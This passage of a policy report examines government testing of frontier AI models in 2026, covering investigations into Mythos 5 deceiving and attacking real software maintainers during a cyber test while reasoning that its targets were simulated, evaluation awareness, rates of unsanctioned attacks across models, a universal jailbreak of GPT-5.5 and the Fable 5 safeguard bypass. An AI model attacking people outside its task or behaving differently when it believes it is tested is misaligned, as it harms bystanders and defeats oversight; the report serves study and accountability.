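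Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations on 23 October 2026. Both concerned alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model use this sort of social engineering against real people.

Anthropic replayed the record of the worst run many times without real internet access, letting the model continue from different points. Bot Mutiny reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points. The share fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing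 with real developers. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" was responsible.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's full report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the compaction summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue or asked it questions. When asked, after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

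Anthropic's edits seem to have worked much better than the institute's, but Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning before the attack began, while the institute changed a summary of the facts when the attack was nearly ready. The results are compatible if the model is easier to divert before it has committed to a plan. In that case, a monitor would have to give its warning early.

The institute's researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the repository, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion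 lets it finish the task. If it were merely confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the target was real.

This is good evidence of a bias but weaker evidence about its cause, because the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and lacked information about its training. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but the researchers found that five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

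### Testing a different version from the one released

The institute stressed that the public could not buy Mythos 5 in the configuration it had tested. Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5, the general-release version, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners without the classifiers built into Fable 5. The test configuration was therefore closer to actual use than these statements suggest.

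Other tests have also used models that differ from the released product. UK AISI tested an unfinished snapshot of Opus 4.5, and any model tested with its safeguards off differs by design.

How well a finding applies to the final version of a model depends on what the testers measured. If a model can plan a network attack with its safeguards off, a product built on the same weights almost certainly has that ability too. A finding about safeguards applies only to the safeguards the testers tried. Findings about a model's inclinations, such as whether it will deceive people to finish a task, are probably the least likely to hold, because a little more training could make those inclinations better or worse. These tests are therefore the most worth repeating on the final version.

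### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, even if testers have the right version. The institute had this problem when it tried to find out whether the July incident was a one-off.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges in which each model had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else. Another AI model simulated the network and the internet, so the models being tested could not reach real people. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task.

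| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic may have corrected the fault after Mythos 5. In the company's own replays, too, its newer models started the attack in at most 13 per cent of cases, and it suggested that better training may have contributed. The institute was not convinced. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often, so they may have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

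The models also held back for different reasons. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5, which never attempted a delivery, mostly cited practical obstacles such as the difficulty of opening an account. Its score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model that reasoned the same way might get past the obstacles.

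Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that concludes its surroundings are fake may attack because, by its reasoning, nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. UK AISI had tested that model before release, with its classifiers off, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks than from earlier OpenAI models. Astra might be more restrained on the real internet, but the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the setting was real, and Mythos 5 had called its real victims "personas". AISI advises treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

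Models' awareness of being tested appears to be increasing. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is justified, because readers cannot correct the results for awareness if they know only how often it occurs.

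Running more trials cannot correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, so testers have to make scenarios more realistic, or compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. Neither method catches awareness that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. Testers with access to the model's internal activity have a better chance of catching it, since they can look for signs of awareness there and try suppressing them to see whether the behaviour changes.

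### Safer test environments

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. Testers must now justify internet access, and the institute checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour it might have missed.

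Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic investigated four incidents in tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it. The testers could not have prevented these incidents by warning Claude that the internet was real, because they did not know it was connected. Engineers have to block the connection and check that the block works. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

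A fully simulated internet is the safest option, but it makes tests less accurate, as Astra's 89 per cent shows. A real connection restricted to a few approved sites would look more realistic to the model but would put other people at greater risk. For most tests the simulation is better, because bystanders have not agreed to take part and testers can report the loss of realism.

Australia's institute will have to solve the same problem before a developer can sensibly give it access to a capable model without safeguards. The Australian government's cyber security website has guidance on *Securing AI testing environments*, and the Australian Signals Directorate has the relevant expertise, but building an environment and monitoring it around the clock would take a large share of a small institute's staff. Running the tests inside a British or American environment would take fewer staff, though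 Australia would need its partner's permission as well as the developer's.

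## Who sees the results and what they can change

When a test ends, the developer normally sees the results first, because only its engineers can fix the model. Everyone else learns of them only if someone decides to pass them on. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer also decides whether to fix a fault, postpone the launch, supply only selected customers or carry on as planned. It then chooses how much to disclose in its system card, the safety document it issues with a model.

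| Who receives a finding | Who decides whether they get it | What may be missing | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The institute, or a security agency if the test is classified | Test questions, secret methods | Fix, delay, restrict or release |
| Ministers and security agencies | The institute and its parent department | Usually little | Ask for a delay, warn others, use whatever legal powers they have |
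| Other governments | The institute, within its confidentiality terms | Trade secrets, classified results | Warn their own citizens, limit their own use |
| The public | The institute, its ministers and the developer | Attack methods, trade secrets, names of companies that refused a test | Avoid the product, press for changes |

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and The Decoder reported that it took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI's published memorandum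 with Britain did not require the company to wait for that check.

The test exposed a serious weakness and OpenAI responded, so "broken" is too strong a word in the Transformer newsletter's headline, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. But nobody outside the company had confirmed that the repair worked.

### Security agencies and other governments

In the United States, developers may no longer be the first to see the results. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Republican senator Ted Budd sent to two White House officials, the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments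 with developers and researchers.

A company could therefore hand over a model and never learn what the testers found. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a classified test may reveal how American spies break into foreign networks. But a developer can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and an agency that collects foreign intelligence may have its own reasons not to disclose it. CISA, whose job is to protect infrastructure, would be the natural agency to warn people at risk. However, the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

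Other governments have even less control over what they receive, because results often contain a developer's confidential information. Australia has no right to see a particular result under its agreements with the British and Canadian institutes or under Anthropic's promise to share findings. For a government in this position, other institutes' published reports are the most dependable source, so a US decision to stop publishing also affects Australia.

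### Fixes and delays

Fixes are the best-documented effect of voluntary testing. After government tests, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day and Anthropic redesigned part of its classifiers. Fixes are also the easiest result for a company to accept, because the company gets a better product and can usually keep its launch date.

Delays are rarer. In June 2026 the White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The Information reported that Altman told staff complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The limited preview began on 26 June. CAISI did more testing, OpenAI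 kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later.

Accounts differ on what the government approved. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also said the government had approved the partners in the preview, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about their participation.

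The official was right about the law, because the June order rules out compulsory licensing. But the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. The government made the request before the final tests, and a source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Nothing public indicates that a particular finding caused the delay or that OpenAI changed the model during those 13 days. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can obtain a delay by asking, but weak evidence that test results can lead to one.

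### The withdrawal of Fable 5

No government is known to have used a voluntary agreement to stop a release. In the closest case to a refusal, the government acted after the launch and had to use other powers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

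Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

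The decisive finding therefore came from another company, and an informal request did not work. The finding also moved through government haphazardly. Amazon's contact was the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. The commerce secretary, Lutnick, signed the letter that imposed the controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

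The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is hard to judge whether the finding justified the response. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the takedown would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

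The controls led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and to restore access on 1 July. The classifier is a large improvement, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often.

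Other developers could learn little from the episode about what would satisfy the government. On 27 June, after the government had cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had been required to do. When the remaining controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but no developer can test a model against that standard. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

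### Warnings

An institute can also warn people who may be harmed, whether or not the developer changes anything. CAISI, for example, published reports on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd argued that the reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In its report on GPT-5.5, UK AISI noted that the model's abilities could also help defenders, and referred them to government work on a possible "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of repairs as AI finds flaws in existing software.

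The British warning was useful but general. It told organisations to prepare for more capable attackers, which they could do without knowing which model the attackers would use. Warning the public against a foreign competitor's product is politically easier than warning them against one from a domestic company that cooperates with the testers, and no comparable CAISI warning about an American model is publicly known.

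### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration implemented the new executive order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The Journal's report, which Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could assist with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

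Asked about the report, the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing. She did not deny or explain the instruction. In his letter of 26 June, Budd, a member of the president's party, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The halt may not have been complete, because the centre's website mentions an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out that June. If the centre keeps reporting faults in Chinese models but withholds those in American ones, readers will get a misleading comparison.

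In October the administration moved to bring the centre, by then called CAISSI, closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre, which suggests that the move was not simply imposed on the department.

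On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) cited two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from a council of advisers.

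Critics told AP that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so that argument deserves some weight. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The informality is also a problem, because a formal transfer would at least show who was responsible for the centre's decisions.

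### British reports and developers' own accounts

UK AISI has continued to publish, including about models that the public could not use. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts. The new version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had previously completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute also published an account of its own accident in July.

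The institute's reports are a better source than a minister's assurance, but they may not be representative of its work. Because the government won't list every model tested, readers cannot tell whether a model without a published report did well, did badly or was never tested.

Developers also report what government testers found, and they choose the parts that help them. When the US government ordered Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic cited the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak as evidence that its safeguards worked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that CAISI researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

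Three weeks earlier, the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing. The public therefore learned a government laboratory's conclusion from the company whose product it had tested, without the number of attempts, the methods or any reservations. The conclusion may well be accurate, but an access agreement should still let an institute publish its own summary whenever a developer quotes the institute's results.

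System cards have a similar weakness because the developer makes the final judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the three models as highly capable in cyber security and in biology and chemistry, then concludes that the company's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. Outsiders can check how well a company supports such conclusions, but usually not whether they are true. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a research centre compared the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without testing the models.

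### Does dependence on developers soften the findings?

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If a harsh report might lead the company to withhold its next model, the testers may soften their wording without being asked. The company can tell customers that government experts have examined its product, and officials may be more willing to listen when it comments on new rules.

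When Altman promised the US institute early access, OpenAI was also supporting a Senate bill that would have made the institute responsible for federal AI safety rules. OpenAI had spent more than three times as much on lobbying in half a year as in all of 2023. TechRadar's 2024 article *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* presents both an attempt at undue influence and a sincere effort to improve safety as plausible.

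The ties have since become closer. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and staff to work alongside the evaluators. An agency with a budget of $10 million a year would find this help very useful and come to depend on it.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, and an agreed scale might have prevented the confusion over Fable 5. But a government that adopts the scale should set its own thresholds for action, or the companies will in effect decide which findings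 matter.

Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 is the closest thing to a test of whether an institute can lose access for being candid. Anthropic left UK AISI out of the model's pre-release testing only weeks after the institute reported Mythos 5's conduct in July. The timing, which Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, looks like retaliation.

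Political pressure is a more likely explanation than punishment, given the White House's reported request that American officials test new models first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access, and that British officials thought it was complying with the administration. Anthropic had also publicly accepted that its model's behaviour contributed to the incident. Under either explanation, the institute did not get to test the model before release.

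Losing access also left a gap in the evidence. In September the main figures on the new model's behaviour came from Anthropic. They showed severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In October UK AISI ran different simulations and found a rate of attempted attacks of 0.3 per cent for the new model. Both tests showed an improvement, but they suggest very different levels of remaining risk, which is a good reason to want more than the developer's result.

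Britain's access had resumed by then, and the institute did not become noticeably gentler. In October it reported something close to motivated reasoning in Mythos 5, and it had already published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. These reports are decent evidence that the institute is not softening its findings, although outsiders cannot see what editors toned down. Dependence on developers for access seems more likely to affect what ministers disclose, since they refuse to name uncooperative companies.

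The case for cooperation is that it gives testers earlier and more detailed information than they could get by confronting a company, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic has given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that it does not sell, and internal security information. CAISI used what it had learned before ChatGPT Agent's launch to find flaws afterwards. An inspector with a legal order could obtain a model, but would find it harder to get the engineers who built it to speak frankly.

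Confrontation has also produced commitments. Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old, so the controls don't explain all of it. But the offer is more specific than any in the published memorandums. The controls also left Anthropic's customers without the models for almost three weeks, and companies would soon become less forthcoming if a government did this often.

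The clearest interference with the institutes in 2026 came from the White House, which stopped one institute from publishing and reportedly asked companies to withhold models from another. Developers may well have influenced the institutes too, in ways that outsiders cannot see. A testing body therefore needs protection from its own government as well as from the companies it tests.

### What can stay secret

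Some findings should stay secret for a time. People could use a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard until the developer repairs the safeguard, and information about making a biological weapon remains dangerous long afterwards. The AP story on ABC News compared AI testing with the US government's crash tests of cars, whose results the public can read. The comparison is fair as an argument for accountability, but publishing some AI test results could help people cause harm in a way that publishing crash-test results does not.

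Most of what the public needs to know is less sensitive. UK AISI disclosed that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak was universal and that the institute had been unable to verify the fix. Neither fact shows an attacker how to carry out the jailbreak. But both could encourage attackers to try, so it can be right to give the developer time to fix the problem before disclosing them. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. An access agreement could include a similar rule, with an exception for the most dangerous details.

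An institute can also publish its conclusion and how confident it is, while sending the evidence to ministers and to a committee that can handle secrets, such as the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Like METR, it could state when somebody has removed evidence and whether its conclusions depend on that evidence.

CAISI's halt went well beyond protecting dangerous details, and the administration has also not published its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An institute could safely disclose which version of a model it tested, for how long and with what access, and whether it rechecked the repairs. It could also name the companies that refused a test, since that would not help an attacker.

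## How the US government affects other countries' access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it, even though the company had signed a memorandum with Britain. A memorandum involves only its two signatories, but an American developer also has to obey American law and stay on reasonable terms with Washington. The US government can limit what developers share abroad by imposing export controls, setting up its own testing framework or making requests, and it did all three between June and September 2026.

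### Export controls and the June directive

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. These rules cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, according to Lawfare. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about products bound for China, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer.

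Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic was of this kind. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

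The department was stretching both powers. Mayer Brown could find no earlier case in which it had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called it odd that Commerce had relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to exclude every foreign national. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

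An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The government withdrew the controls within three weeks, which appears to have left the legal questions unresolved for the next company that receives such a letter.

The White House and Anthropic blamed each other for the confrontation over the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the issue was serious but easy to resolve, and that it was up to Anthropic to resolve it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular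 codebase and fix its flaws. It said that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness of that size, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Nearly 80 cyber security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

The alleged fault had little to do with users' nationality, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American. Officials probably used export law because it was the quickest power they could find when Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. Foreign users were therefore affected by a mainly domestic dispute about safeguards.

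The ban made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it extended to cyber defenders from America's international partners. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had his government spend the weekend lobbying for British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the wording of the ban made no exception for testers either.

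The US government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For the next four days, foreign engineers at those organisations could use the model but the British government could not. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining limits on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

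### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a gentler and more permanent way for the government to see models first. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities reach a threshold on a classified benchmark. A model unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly build the benchmark and design the framework, consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting several of the same officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although that centre has tested more models than any other part of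 the US government has publicly reported testing.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or approval requirement.

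The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, not at the public launch. A developer that planned to supply partners on 1 October could give the government the model from 1 September, and the public launch might follow some weeks after the partner release.

The order does not mention allied governments or define a trusted partner, so it is unclear where a foreign institute fits into this timetable. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it would normally receive a model when the American period ends. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so a similar schedule would give British testers about that long before the public launch. If UK AISI doesn't count, the framework does not include it. But the order does not prevent a developer from giving British and American testers a model at the same time.

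The agencies had 60 days to produce the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Axios reported that the review would apply only to models with private weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It was unclear whether the White House would publish the details, and CBS News reported in September that it still had not.

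The US government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to score below the threshold. That reason does not justify hiding the rules on timing, confidentiality and sharing with allies. Without knowing those rules, another government cannot tell how far it can rely on its own agreement with an American developer.

The White House spokeswoman, Huston, defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the review could be after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer may legally decline to take part, but it would have to consider how officials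 might respond. Taking part doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still had to withdraw it.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the necessary expertise could catch a mistake. The federation also objected that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

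The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It acknowledged that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thought this manageable because the centres already work for the agencies concerned.

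The first criticism slightly overstates the NSA's power, since the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, but all three belong to the same administration. The missing criteria are the bigger problem for other countries. Published criteria could state whether a foreign testing institute is eligible, whereas American research centres might make the tests more accurate without giving any ally earlier access to a model.

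### The September request and the October reversal

An informal request needs no legal basis and leaves no document for anyone to challenge. The White House had already used one in June to get OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI and the administration regarded that model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI complied, although Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

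On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan noted. Both companies declined to comment.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that reviewing new models first had long been "our policy". That claim is hard to reconcile with a British institute testing Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases, unless American testers had finished with both models first. The US may always have gone first, with Britain following soon afterwards, in which case only the length of Britain's wait changed in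 September.

The administration reversed the request within three weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of that report, described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times gave no official explanation for the reversal, and neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Britain's AI minister, Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that access would continue.

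### Which models Britain missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model clearly known to have launched before UK AISI had access to it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

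The evidence about the next three models is weaker. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked all three to the White House request, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
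| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved US organisations | No, but it had tested the model by 23 October |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, but it had tested the model by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not; no later test is publicly known |

The institute's study of simulated cyber attacks, published on 23 October, includes the later tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The delay was therefore at most about seven weeks for Mythos 5.1 and a month for Opus 5.5. These delays were short by government standards, but they covered the time when a finding could most easily have changed the launch. Neither Britain nor the developers appear to have said which models the institute has received early since the reversal.

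The European Union had to wait longer for the Mythos models. After months of talks, its cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's launch. At that point it had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to TNW.

### Should American testers go first?

The security argument for getting access first is strongest for models that can find unknown flaws in software. A government that has such a model early can find and fix weaknesses in its own networks before attackers gain similar tools. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse for this purpose, where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk that a model, or information about how to misuse it, will leak. UK AISI's accident in July, when agents in its tests attacked real software projects,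 lends some support to this concern, although no American official is reported to have cited it.

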